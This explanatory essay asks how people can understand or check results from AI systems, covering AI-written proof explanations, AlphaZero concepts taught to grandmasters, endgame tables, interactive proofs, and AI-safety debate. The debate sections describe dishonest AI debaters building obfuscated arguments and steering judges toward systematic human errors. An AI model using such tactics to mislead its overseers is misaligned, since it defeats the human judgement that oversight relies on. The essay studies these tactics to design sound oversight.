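Pafnuty Chebyshev conjectured in 1853 that primes with remainder 3 on division by 4 outweigh those with remainder 1, if larger primes are given less weight in a certain way. Neroli (2026) explains in *On the Fujii conjectures* that this is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis for a close relative of the zeta function. Alpöge's proof covers that function too, so it settles Chebyshev's conjecture. Neroli also uses this case of the hypothesis to disprove one conjecture from 1988 and prove another. None of this requires knowing what a theta lift is. But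 a mathematician who uses only the theorem learns nothing from the method, and Maynard and his colleagues had hoped for ideas that would work on other problems.

### Explanations written with AI

Litt's first reason suggests a remedy: AI systems might also become better at explaining proofs. They already do much of this work. Claude helped Sernau shorten the code, Rubinstein wrote the guide with Claude, Codex and Gemini, and Holtz used ChatGPT. In Zagreb, a team under Siniša Slijepčević used its own AI platform, Aleph, to turn the code into an article within a few days. In srednja.hr's *Velik uspjeh profesora PMF-a*, Slijepčević said the team had also given the proof a much clearer logical structure. He advised readers who wanted to know more about the zeta function to ask a chatbot.

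If people can read a proof only after an AI has rewritten it, they may still be trusting the AI, now to explain the proof correctly. That depends on how much of the explanation they can follow. Claude Fable 5.2 wrote the website on which Dunn explains why Euler's sum and product agree. A reader who has followed that explanation can see that every whole number appears exactly once, and would notice if a term were missing. They no longer need to trust Claude about it, just as a student who has followed Euclid's proof doesn't need to trust Euclid.

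Rubinstein's guide deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and two further estimates. It proves the two estimates from published theorems, so a number theorist can check those proofs by hand, no matter who wrote them. It reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. For these, the number theorist has to trust the Lean code and trust that the hypotheses in the guide match what the code proves. The checkers did not test that match, and Anders Hansen's team found places where the paper and the code differed for the Navier–Stokes proof.

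The accounts with more than a thousand pages have this risk throughout. They link the written argument to the code, which makes the two easier to compare, but AI wrote much of the text. A fluent account could also make readers feel they understand the argument when they don't, as people do with zips and flush toilets. Readers would discover the gap only by working through the steps or trying to use the ideas on something new.

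On 29 November Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, announced that it had extended the method to a wider family of zeta functions. A check the next day found that the formal proof compiles and relies on three outside assumptions. People still have to confirm that these match the published theorems they are meant to represent. By Alison Hills's standard, an extension like this would be good evidence of understanding if a mathematician had worked it out. When an AI does much of the work, the extension shows that the method applies more widely, but not whether any person understands it well enough to extend it themselves.

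## AlphaZero and the grandmasters: learning from a stronger player

Mathematicians may need years to find out how much they can learn from an AI's proof, but chess and Go players can try a new idea in their next game. Programs play both games far better than any person, so people have plenty to learn from them, and the results show who was right even if nobody can explain why. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a former world champion at Go, and one of its moves astonished Lee and the commentators. Its successor AlphaZero learned chess purely by playing against itself.

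AlphaZero had never seen a human game, but McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) found in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* that its internal activity matches many concepts human players use. The harder question is whether people can learn the ideas they don't already share with it.

### Concepts as directions

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for such ideas and tried to teach them to grandmasters. AlphaZero's neural network turns each chess position into long lists of numbers, one for each layer. The researchers represented a concept as a direction, which is a set of weights, one for each number in a list. Multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

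To find the weights, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had examined and rejected before moving. A computer found weights that gave the chosen line the higher score at every step, using as few of the numbers as possible. Suppose a list had only three numbers. After one move, the chosen line gives 4, 7, 2 and the rejected line gives 6, 3, 2. After the next move, they give 5, 8, 1 and 5, 6, 3. A weight on the second number alone is enough, because 7 is more than 3 and 8 is more than 6. The real lists had up to 16,384 numbers, and the weights came without a name or description.

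Many directions found in this way represent familiar ideas or apply to only one position. The researchers therefore focused on positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The stronger version would score about 61% against the weaker one, so these positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero had learned late.

They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than a fifth of the concept's positions. They trained this student on some of the positions and tested it on others. It improved much more than when they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

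Finally, they kept a concept only if they could reconstruct its direction more accurately from AlphaZero's games than from human grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

### Four players and thirteen concepts

All four grandmasters held or had held world championship titles. Each first tried to solve puzzles on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's best lines, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

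| Grandmaster | Solved before study | Solved after study |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four players improved, and their combined success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Each player studied different concepts, 13 in all. Scores rose on eight of these, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If study made no difference and each of the ten changes was equally likely to be a rise or a fall, eight or more would be rises about one time in 18. Schut and colleagues call their study a proof of concept.

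The study also had no comparison group. Puzzles were randomly assigned to come before or after study, so the later ones were not easier by design. But after seeing a dozen strange solutions, the players may have just looked harder for strange moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but think it is less likely with players who search for surprising moves all the time. They could have tested it by having some players study one concept and solve puzzles on another. If those players had improved just as much, it would have suggested that they had learned something general rather than the concept they studied.

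*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". That conclusion is too broad. Grandmasters saw only concepts that the AI student could learn, so the study could not test ideas that are very hard to teach. The 97.6% of concepts that the AI student failed to learn are not evidence of a human limit either, because no person tried to learn them and many were probably not useful.

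### Finding the move and stating the idea

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to the square e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero's line also puts the bishop on e3, but moves it to g5 first. Black advances a pawn to h6 to drive it away, and the bishop retreats to e3. The pawn's advance weakens the protection around Black's king, so a few moves later White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and still stand better. White would be lost after the same exchange if the pawn had not moved.

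A club player can follow this explanation, even though one of the world's best players missed the idea. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero makes a quiet queen move and later advances a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster explained that the queen move keeps out an enemy knight, protects one pawn and supports the advance of the other. But Schut and colleagues admit that it is unclear exactly what the two puzzles have in common. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before studying and two of four afterwards.

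The players could therefore explain individual moves, but nobody has clearly stated the concept that links them. People often have a skill without being able to state the rule behind it. English speakers say "a big red ball" and never "a red big ball", but few could say why. Alison Hills says that understanding includes being able to deal with new cases and to explain in one's own words. The grandmasters showed some ability to deal with new cases, but the study gives little evidence that they could explain the concepts as a whole.

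The problem may partly be a lack of words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) argues that people need new terms for machine concepts. A new term would help only if players could agree on which positions it described.

An experiment with a much simpler game did have comparison groups. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries in Human Populations*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) had 1,155 people choose ten moves through networks whose links were worth between −50 and 400 points. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach the links worth 400. A learning program found this strategy by practising on 1,000 networks in five minutes, while people managed six networks in the same time. Only one of the 600 people in all-human groups discovered it.

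Another 15 groups had three programs among their eight first-generation players. People in each later generation chose a player from the previous one, watched that player's moves and copied them. In nine of these groups, the strategy survived through all four later generations. When the researchers asked people to describe in writing how they had played, about 30% to 50% mentioned accepting losses. Some of the others may never have learned the strategy, so this does not show how many people could use it without stating it. Almost nobody derived the strategy, even though it fits in one sentence and many people could understand it.

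AI systems could also teach in words. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests that a model could discuss a chess concept with a learner, give examples and set quizzes. The learner would then have to recognise the concept in new positions. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), models can already justify their moves in English.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends a demanding test for such teaching, which it calls "ultra-strong" machine learning. The machine must explain what it has learned in a way that improves people's performance more than studying the data alone would. The study of grandmasters could not test this because the players received only examples. Giving half of them explanations as well would show whether the explanations helped.

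### Go after 2016

Go provides evidence from far more players. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021. The study used KataGo, another superhuman program, to estimate a player's chance of winning after each move and after the program's own choice. If the program's move gave a 55% chance and the player's gave 52%, the player's move scored 97 out of 100. The quality of play changed little for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other strong programs in 2017.

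Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that created a sequence not found in their records of earlier play. Before the programs arrived, these moves scored about 0.6 points lower than other moves, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards, the gap was about 0.1 points.

The players had evidently learned something they could apply to new positions, since memorising the programs' moves cannot fully explain their improvement. They also improved on the 60% of moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and in their replies to opponents who had just departed from the program's line. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games no longer matched any earlier game by move 21.

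The study covered only the first 60 moves of each game, and it cannot rule out other causes. But it is hard to think of another event that would have improved play so suddenly after 66 years. The records contain only moves, so they do not show whether players could explain why their new moves were better.

### A win in 517 moves

A chess program's advice is not always useful to people. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) points out that a program may rate a position as good for a player who could benefit only by finding a precise series of best moves. Endgame tables are an extreme example. They give the result of perfect play for positions with up to seven pieces, including the kings, or about 428 trillion positions.

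A computer builds a table by working backwards. It lists every position in which White has checkmated Black, then every position in which White can give mate in one move. It then adds the positions in which every move by Black leads to one already listed, and so on until there are no more to add. White cannot force a win in any remaining position. Anyone can check a single entry against the entries for the positions that can follow it. If the table lists a position as a win in 40 moves, White must have a move after which every reply leads to a win in 39 or fewer.

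In 1851 the chess experts Bernhard Horwitz and Josef Kling proposed that a king and knight could draw against a king and two bishops, but the tables show that the bishops generally win, in up to 78 moves. The grandmaster John Nunn has written three books based on detailed study of the tables, so people have learned from parts of them.

No one has yet made sense of other parts. Stiller (1996), in *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames*, reported a record win that takes 243 moves to reach a simpler ending. White has a rook and a knight against two knights. ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes the full route to mate, which takes 262 moves. The only winning first move is a king move, although neither side is threatening anything. White sometimes seems to make no progress for dozens of moves, or traps the black knights and then releases them for another 30 or 40.

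Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval found a much longer win in 2006. White has a queen and a knight against a rook, a bishop and a knight, and needs 517 moves to reach a simpler ending. *An ultimate Steel King* (2006), a page of the writer Tim Krabbé's chess diary, prints every move. It also gives a 330-move win in which a white knight stays on one square for 76 moves, and calls the play "weird, incomprehensible and beautiful".

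### Whether there is anything to understand

No one has explained the 517-move win in a way that a person could use to play it. People may not have found the explanation yet, or there may not be one.

The length of a win doesn't determine whether people can understand it. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. Nine discs take 511 moves, but a simple rule covers them all. On every other turn, the player moves the smallest disc to the next peg, always in the same direction. On the turns in between, the player makes the only legal move that doesn't involve the smallest disc.

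People also do not need perfect moves to win. A table for king and queen against king covers tens of thousands of positions, and its longest win takes ten moves. Beginners learn to drive the lone king to the edge of the board and bring up their own king. They may take twenty moves, but they can explain what they are doing. Some of the moves in the long wins may look senseless only because the table always gives the fastest win and the slowest defence, even if a different choice would change the length of a 500-move win by just one move.

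A slower plan might be easier to understand, although in the 517-move position it would still need at least 517 moves against the best defence. Players have little reason to look for one, because under tournament rules either player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move.

Some chess tables can be made much shorter because they contain patterns. Michie (1982) compared ways for a computer to solve a difficult classification problem in chess. A look-up table needed about 68,000 words of memory, while a decision tree, which is a branching series of questions, needed only about 2,500. Even a tree of that size could be hard for a person to follow.

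In one sense, even the seven-piece table has a very short description. A program containing the rules of chess and the method of working backwards would fit on a few pages, and it could produce the whole table. Most of the possible lamps with five switches have no rule much shorter than their tables. The chess program, however, needs an enormous calculation to give an answer. People would need a rule that is both short and quick to use, and there may not be one.

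In a test like the one with the AI student, researchers could train a network on some positions from an ending and see whether it finds the winning moves in others without calculating ahead. If a network far smaller than the table succeeded, there would be a pattern to explain, though perhaps not one that people could learn. If many networks failed, that would be weak evidence that there was no pattern.

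If the 262-move win follows no pattern, the king's first step is right only because every other move lets Black escape somewhere in a vast tree of continuations. A being with enough memory could go through the whole tree and see each alternative fail. It would have followed an argument too long for any person, like a very long proof, but it would have no general idea about kings and knights to teach us. The tables would show a deeper limit on human understanding only if such an idea existed and people could not learn it.

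## Convincing a colour-blind person: checking without seeing why

A being that had worked through a whole tree of chess moves might have no general idea to teach, but it might still be able to convince people that a position is won. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have studied how someone who knows an answer can convince someone who couldn't work it out themselves. The method can be illustrated with a pair of socks.

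A colour-blind person has two socks that look identical to them, but a friend with normal colour vision says one is red and the other green. The colour-blind person turns away, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the socks, then shows them again and asks the friend whether the socks were swapped. If the socks were the same, the friend could only guess, and would be right half the time. The chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is 1 in 1,048,576. After 20 right answers, the colour-blind person has strong reason to believe the socks differ, even though the two still look identical to them.

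The test shows that the friend can tell the socks apart, but not how, since one sock might have a loose thread. To test the claim about colour, the colour-blind person could cover the labels on twenty new pairs and ask the friend to name each colour.

*Colorblind Friend Proof Example*, which tells the story with two balls, points out that the colour-blind person learns only that the balls differ, not which one is red. The test also convinces only the person who does the swapping, because anyone who watched a recording could suspect that the two friends had agreed on the answers beforehand.

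### Interactive proofs

*Interactive Proofs*, a set of notes on cryptography, uses a version of this test to introduce the general idea of an interactive proof. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier of a claim. The verifier has only polynomial time but can ask questions and toss coins. If the claim is true, an honest prover must be able to convince the verifier. If it is false, every prover must fail, except with a small probability that the verifier can reduce as far as they like by repeating the process.

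The coin flips are essential because, if the verifier chose questions by a fixed rule, the prover could work out the whole conversation in advance and send it as a written certificate. The verifier would then gain nothing from asking questions and could check only problems in NP.

A verifier that can flip coins can check far more, as far as anyone knows. On 13 December 1989 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan announced a way to check enormous sums, now called the sum-check. Thirteen days later Adi Shamir extended it to prove that two classes of problems, IP and PSPACE, are the same. IP contains the problems that have interactive proofs. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve, however long it takes, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. Shamir published the proof in *IP = PSPACE* (1992).

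PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns, as well as the "no" answers that certificates in NP do not cover. In principle, a prover could convince someone with a laptop that there is no shorter round trip through the 24,978 places in Sweden. But a prover using the sum-check would have to add up more terms than there are atoms in the observable universe, so the theorem describes what a verifier could check if such a prover existed.

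### Checking a sum

A small sum shows how the method works. Let g(x, y) = x + 2xy, with all arithmetic done modulo 7. This means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 7, so 20 becomes 6. The prover claims to know the total of g over the four ways of setting x and y to 0 or 1. The values are g(0, 0) = 0, g(0, 1) = 0, g(1, 0) = 1 and g(1, 1) = 3, so the true total is 4.

The prover first leaves x as a variable, X, and sums over y alone, which gives g(X, 0) + g(X, 1) = X + 3X = 4X. The verifier checks that the values of this polynomial at 0 and 1 add up to the claimed total, then picks a random number from 0 to 6 to replace X. Suppose it is 5. Since 4 × 5 leaves remainder 6 when divided by 7, the prover must now show that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 6 modulo 7, which is a sum of two terms instead of four. The second polynomial is g(5, Y) = 5 + 10Y, or 5 + 3Y modulo 7. The verifier checks it in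 the same way, picks another random number, say 2, and calculates g(5, 2) directly.

The right-hand column shows what happens to a prover who claims that the total is 5.

| Step | True claim | False claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed total | 4 | 5 |
| First polynomial | 4X | 5X |
| Its values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 4 = 4 | 0 + 5 = 5 |
| Its value at the random number 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Second polynomial | 5 + 3Y | 5 + Y |
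| Its values at 0 and 1 | 5 + 1 = 6 | 5 + 6 = 4 |
| Its value at the random number 2 | 4 | 0 |
| g(5, 2), which the verifier works out | 4 | 4 |
| Result | The verifier accepts | The verifier rejects |

The dishonest prover cannot send 4X, because its values at 0 and 1 do not add up to 5. Any other polynomial of this kind agrees with 4X for at most one of the seven possible numbers. For 5X that number is 0. If the verifier picks 0, the prover's next claim is true and the prover can be honest from then on. Otherwise the next claim is also false, and the prover has one more chance in seven of escaping detection. The overall chance of escape is at most 13/49, about 27%. Ten repetitions reduce it to less than one in half a million, and so would a single run with a large enough prime in place of 7.

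A prover who knew the random number in advance could cheat easily. If the number were 5, the prover could send the constant 6 as the first polynomial. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 12, which is 5 modulo 7, and its value at 5 is correct.

With two variables, the verifier could easily add up the four values directly. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰ values, and a computer that added a billion of them a second would need about 40 trillion years. The sum-check takes 100 rounds, and the verifier needs only one value of g. That value need not be part of the sum, just as g(5, 2) is not one of the four values above, so the verifier can end up sure of the total without having seen any of the numbers that were added.

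Many questions that do not look like sums can be put in this form. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y). The total then counts the ways to make every condition in a list true. If the total is zero, and the prime is large enough that a nonzero count cannot wrap round to zero, the conditions cannot all be true together. Shamir's extension covers questions such as whether a player has a move that wins against every reply.

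### Two provers who compete

The sum-check needs a formula that still makes sense when x is 5. This is a problem for supervising AI, because the answers people care about often depend on human judgement. Someone can judge whether a study is well designed, which gives a 1 or a 0, but that judgement is undefined when x is 5. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that IP = PSPACE fails once the verifier can consult a "black box" of this kind. A second prover who competes with the first can take the formula's place.

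*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a form of scalable oversight, a way for people to supervise AI systems on tasks they cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems answer a question, take turns making short statements, and try to win a human judge's verdict. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

One of their examples is counting primes. Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 primes below 100, when there are 25. The judge asks her for the count in each half, and she says 15 below 50 and 11 from 50 to 99. The first count is right, so Bob challenges the second. Alice keeps splitting the challenged range, and Bob keeps challenging the half with the false count, through 75–99, 88–99, 88–93 and 91–93, until Alice has to say that 91 is prime. The judge divides 91 by 7, gets 13, and declares Bob the winner.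 The judge has done six additions and one division. A debate about the primes below a trillion would need about 40 rounds instead of six.

Here Bob exposes the lie, because he knows where it is and wants to win, whereas the sum-check relies on a random number. If Alice had told the truth, Bob would have had nothing to find, and the judge would have believed her total after seeing only a few of the counts.

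Irving and his colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, debate can settle any problem in PSPACE even if the judge has only polynomial time. Their theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, and that the judge applies a fixed procedure without mistakes. In a small experiment, the judge was a program that had to identify a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% of the time when an honest and a lying debater took turns choosing them and the liar had to name a digit in advance.

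The judge may need to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) consider a debate in which Alice writes out every step of a calculation and Bob points to one he says is wrong. If each step combines two binary digits into one and there are about a million steps, the judge can decide after reading 23 binary digits, of which 20 identify the step and three are its two inputs and its result.

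A judge can even rule on steps that contain unfamiliar words. Irving and colleagues imagine a dispute about a proof thousands of pages long, which comes down to whether "the free functor is unique" follows from three earlier statements about functors. Someone who has never heard of a functor could check this from the form of the sentences, much as a child can apply the NAND rule without knowing that it adds numbers. In theory, a small working memory is no obstacle either, because the theorem allows for a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a debate of a hundred. Irving and colleagues admit that readers will feel uneasy about relying on such a judge in practice, partly because people often reason with concepts that they cannot reduce to rules.

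### Errors that neither side can find

Bob could trace Alice's lie about the primes only because he could count the primes in every range himself. Real AI systems have limited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed debates in which the honest side needs only a polynomial number of steps, even against a liar who can use exponentially many. But their method requires Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge.

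A full argument can be far too long. Suppose an AI system reaches an answer in a million steps that people cannot judge, and each of these breaks down into a million steps that they can. The full argument has a trillion steps. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a shortcut in which Alice writes out the first million, Bob challenges one, and Alice breaks down only that one. She then writes two million steps instead of a trillion. But this works only if Bob knows which step to challenge.

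Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, found that a dishonest debater can often prevent this. Their simplest example uses a number that is the product of two secret primes, here with about 300 digits each. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice claims it is prime anyway. She divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says none contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range but not which. If he picks a range without a factor, everything Alice says from then on is true and he loses. If only one range in each round contains a factor, his chance of choosing correctly three times in a row is 1 in 1,000, and it would take about 300 rounds to get down to a single number.

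Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. They doubted that this example would cause trouble, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on finding factors. They worried more about ordinary physics questions, on which people in their trials had built flawed arguments that looked just like honest ones. In both cases the judge sees a long argument, one debater who says it is sound, and another who says it has a mistake somewhere. Almost every step the judge could check is correct. Even a judge who is 99.9% sure of each of 1,000 steps has reason to doubt the conclusion, because the chance that every step is correct is only 37% if mistakes occur independently.

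The problem affects honest experts too. Barnes and Christiano think experts are often right to be 90% confident of something even when they could not, in a reasonable time, write an argument for it that a layperson could check step by step. A doctor who has seen thousands of X-rays may recognise a fracture at once, using concepts learned from practice rather than from an argument. If an AI system's knowledge is like this, its honest arguments may be as long and fragile as dishonest ones.

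Bob could try to fix this by giving Alice a similar problem whose answer he knows. He can multiply two primes himself and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy can't tell, Alice had no basis for her claims about the original number. However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* also gives problems for which nobody can create such a test, so this does not work in general.

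### Estimating where the error is

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method in which Bob no longer has to find the error. Alice, the prover, divides her claim into smaller ones, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice then has to choose a claim for which his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward is larger the further off his estimate is.

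In the example with the secret primes, Bob can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, so he gives each of Alice's claims that a range has no factor a 90% chance of being true. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so the claim she picks is probably true, and Bob's estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If she divides that range into ten again, his estimates will be off by about 1 point. Her dishonest argument gains her very little because she can't find Bob's errors to exploit them. But if Bob gave low estimates to claims that Alice knew to be true, she could pick the one he underestimated most and win.

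This protects the judge from obfuscated arguments, but an honest Alice can win only if two assumptions hold. She must know the answers to all the smaller claims, and her argument must be stable, meaning that small errors in Bob's estimates make only a small difference to the conclusion. Suppose she claims that most studies of a drug support it, and two thirds of them do. If Bob's estimate for each study is off by 1 percentage point, his estimate for the conclusion can be off by at most 4 percentage points. But in a chain of 1,000 steps that all have to be right, an error of a tenth of a point in each estimate could add up to 100 points.

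Mathematical proofs are usually chains of this kind, so the method may reject a correct one. The paper suggests using a proof checker such as Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. The method's guarantee holds on average across questions, not for each one. Bob also needs more computing power than Alice, and in the proof the amount he needs grows roughly eightfold with each claim Alice adds to a round. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists reducing this amount as an open problem.

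An earlier version of the paper, which sets out a theory of how to catch hidden errors, had a mistake in its main theorem because it defined stability incorrectly. The original authors missed the mistake, but three other researchers found and corrected it and are now co-authors.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler method that the same three researchers helped to develop. Suppose a conclusion counts as true if at least 50 of 99 papers support it, and Alice says that 66 do. If the conclusion is false, at most 49 papers support it, so Alice is wrong about at least 17 of her 66. Bob can check one of the 66 at random and have at least about a 26% chance of catching her. The chance that ten independent picks would all miss is at most about 5%. If Alice said that only 50 papers supported the conclusion, a single false claim could mislead the judge,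 and Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. The rules therefore let Bob win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to small errors.

Li and colleagues prove that honesty is each side's best strategy on every question, whatever the other side does. The number of debates needed still grows quickly if the judge cannot assess a paper directly and the debate has to continue. With five levels like the first, Bob's chance of reaching a false claim at the bottom is about 1 in 1,000, so he would need thousands of debates to be confident, far fewer than the 9.5 billion claims in the full argument. Li and colleagues also prove that no other method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box.

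### What the judge needs and what the judge learns

All these results require a question with a definite answer, such as "Did I swap the socks?" or "How many primes are there below 100?" The question "Is this tax fair?" may not have one unless people first agree on how the answer depends on simpler judgements. Without that agreement, a debate can show what the judge finds convincing, but there is no correct verdict to check the judge's decision against.

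The verifier must also judge the last step correctly. This is easy when the step is dividing 91 by 7. If the step is deciding whether a study is sound, people may repeatedly make the same mistake. A dishonest debater could then steer every debate towards that mistake, so repeating the debate would not help. UK AISI's *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such errors as a weak point of debate. Its *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, a plan for using debate to show that an AI system is safe, lists good human input among the things still needed.

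Single-prover proofs also depend on random choices that the prover cannot predict. If the sighted friend could see the swaps in a mirror, 20 right answers would prove nothing about the socks. Debate does not need random choices because an opponent looks for the error, but the result then depends on the opponent. *How to Avoid Debate* objects that two AI systems may not be equally capable and that both may be untruthful, and it looks for single-prover proofs that still work when the answer depends on human judgement.

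When these conditions hold, the verifier gets very good grounds for belief. Thomas Tymoczko's Martians had to accept whatever Simon announced because he had been right before. With an interactive proof, they could test each announcement without trusting him, but they still would not know why any of his theorems was true. A verifier who has finished a sum-check with 100 variables cannot explain the total or predict how it would change if the formula were slightly different, so by Alison Hills's standard, the verifier has understood nothing about why the answer is right.

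Sometimes the verifier does learn more than the answer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) shows that when a debate depends on human judgement, there is no general way to keep the prover's solution secret from both the opponent and the judge at once. But knowing a solution, such as the factors of 8,051, is not the same as having an explanation.

An explanation can be available to someone who does not yet have it. The colour-blind person could study why the friend sees two colours, as physicists have studied ultraviolet light without seeing it. But they would not learn the reason from the friend's correct answers about the socks, however many there were.

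## People judging AI answers they could not have produced

In a sum-check, the verifier has an exact claim to test. People usually want something less exact from an AI system, such as a diagnosis, a large program or a plan for a factory. They already have to judge such answers from systems that know more than they do, and some researchers fear that this will become impossible as the systems improve. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

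1. To supervise a system, people must be able to judge its answers.
2. To judge an answer, people must understand why it is right or wrong.
3. A capable enough system will give some answers that people cannot understand, even after the best explanation.
4. So people will be unable to supervise such a system fully.

### An air conditioner in the eleventh century

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, imagines showing people in the eleventh century a sketch of an air conditioner. They want cooler houses, and they would understand why someone might run river water over nearby surfaces. But they would not recognise the sketch as a good plan, because they do not know the facts that make it work. The page *strong uncontainability*, which has a version of the same example, mentions two of these facts: how pressure relates to temperature, and that electricity can drive a compressor.

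The people in the example lack information, not ability. An air conditioner squeezes a gas, which heats it. The gas loses that heat outdoors and then expands, which makes it colder than the room. A good teacher with a hand pump could explain this to someone from the eleventh century in an afternoon. That person could also check the plan without any explanation, by running the machine in one of two similar rooms. Yudkowsky rules out both the explanation and the trial run, so the example shows only that people may be unable to judge a plan from the plan alone. That is still a serious problem if the plan could do permanent damage, because people need to judge such a plan before trying it.

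*Strong uncontainability* ends with the harder question of whether a superintelligent machine could have abilities that nobody could explain to us, even after we had seen them at work. A chimpanzee that came across an air conditioner would be in a similar position, unable to understand it however good the teacher was.

### Yampolskiy's two claims

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy says he thinks human understanding has limits even when everything is explained. His "unexplainability" claim is that for some decisions made by advanced AI systems, no explanation is both completely accurate and comprehensible. His "incomprehensibility" claim is that for some of these systems' decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation. The two claims are nearly the same if "comprehensible"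 means comprehensible to people.

Yampolskiy's main example is a system that uses a hundred facts about an applicant to decide whether to grant a mortgage. The applicant would learn very little from a list of all hundred facts and their weights. Naming the two most important facts would be clearer but inaccurate, since the other 98 could have changed the decision. Yampolskiy supports this with a result about compression. There are fewer short descriptions than possible patterns, as with the five-switch lamp, so some decisions may have no exact account shorter than the full calculation.

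The result is correct, but it concerns all possible decisions and does not show that the decisions people care about are like this. Complete accuracy is also a very demanding standard. Suppose the bank tells the applicant that the system would have approved the loan if their income had been £5,000 higher and everything else the same. This explanation is short and exactly true, and the bank can check it by rerunning the application with the higher income. It leaves out most of the calculation, but it may be all the applicant needs.

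Yampolskiy also argues that understanding a concept requires a certain level of intelligence. He predicts that nobody could understand a concept that required an IQ of 250, since nobody has ever scored that high. But an IQ score ranks a person against other people, and a score of 250 is ten standard deviations above average, a rank too extreme for anyone to hold in a population of billions. The prediction needs a different scale, one that measures the amount of ability a concept could require.

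Yampolskiy concedes that understanding an algorithm takes less intelligence than creating it, though he thinks both could be beyond the smartest human. He also treats the ideal explanation of a decision as a proof that it is correct, and points out that a proof can be too long for anyone to read through. But the proof assistant Lean can check such a proof. Even if Yampolskiy is right that people would not understand some answers, they might still be able to judge them, because judging may not require understanding.

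### Finding a fault and confirming it

People can often judge an answer they could not have found. In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Four points can form five such pairs if they are the corners of two equilateral triangles that share a side. Erdős conjectured an upper limit for large n, and experts believed him for eighty years. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the conjecture. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) recounts that nine mathematicians published a paper the same day that verified the argument and explained it in terms their colleagues could follow. Although none of them had found the argument, they understood it well enough to simplify and improve it.

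People with less training may need help to judge an answer. In a talk published as *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the AI researcher Jan Leike describes a model that writes an entire code base. People would miss many of its subtle bugs, but if a second model pointed out a possible bug, they could decide much more easily whether it was real. Suppose a program crashes when a customer's order list is empty. Someone might read thousands of lines of code without noticing the bug, but could confirm it in a minute by trying an empty list. Leike's general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation.

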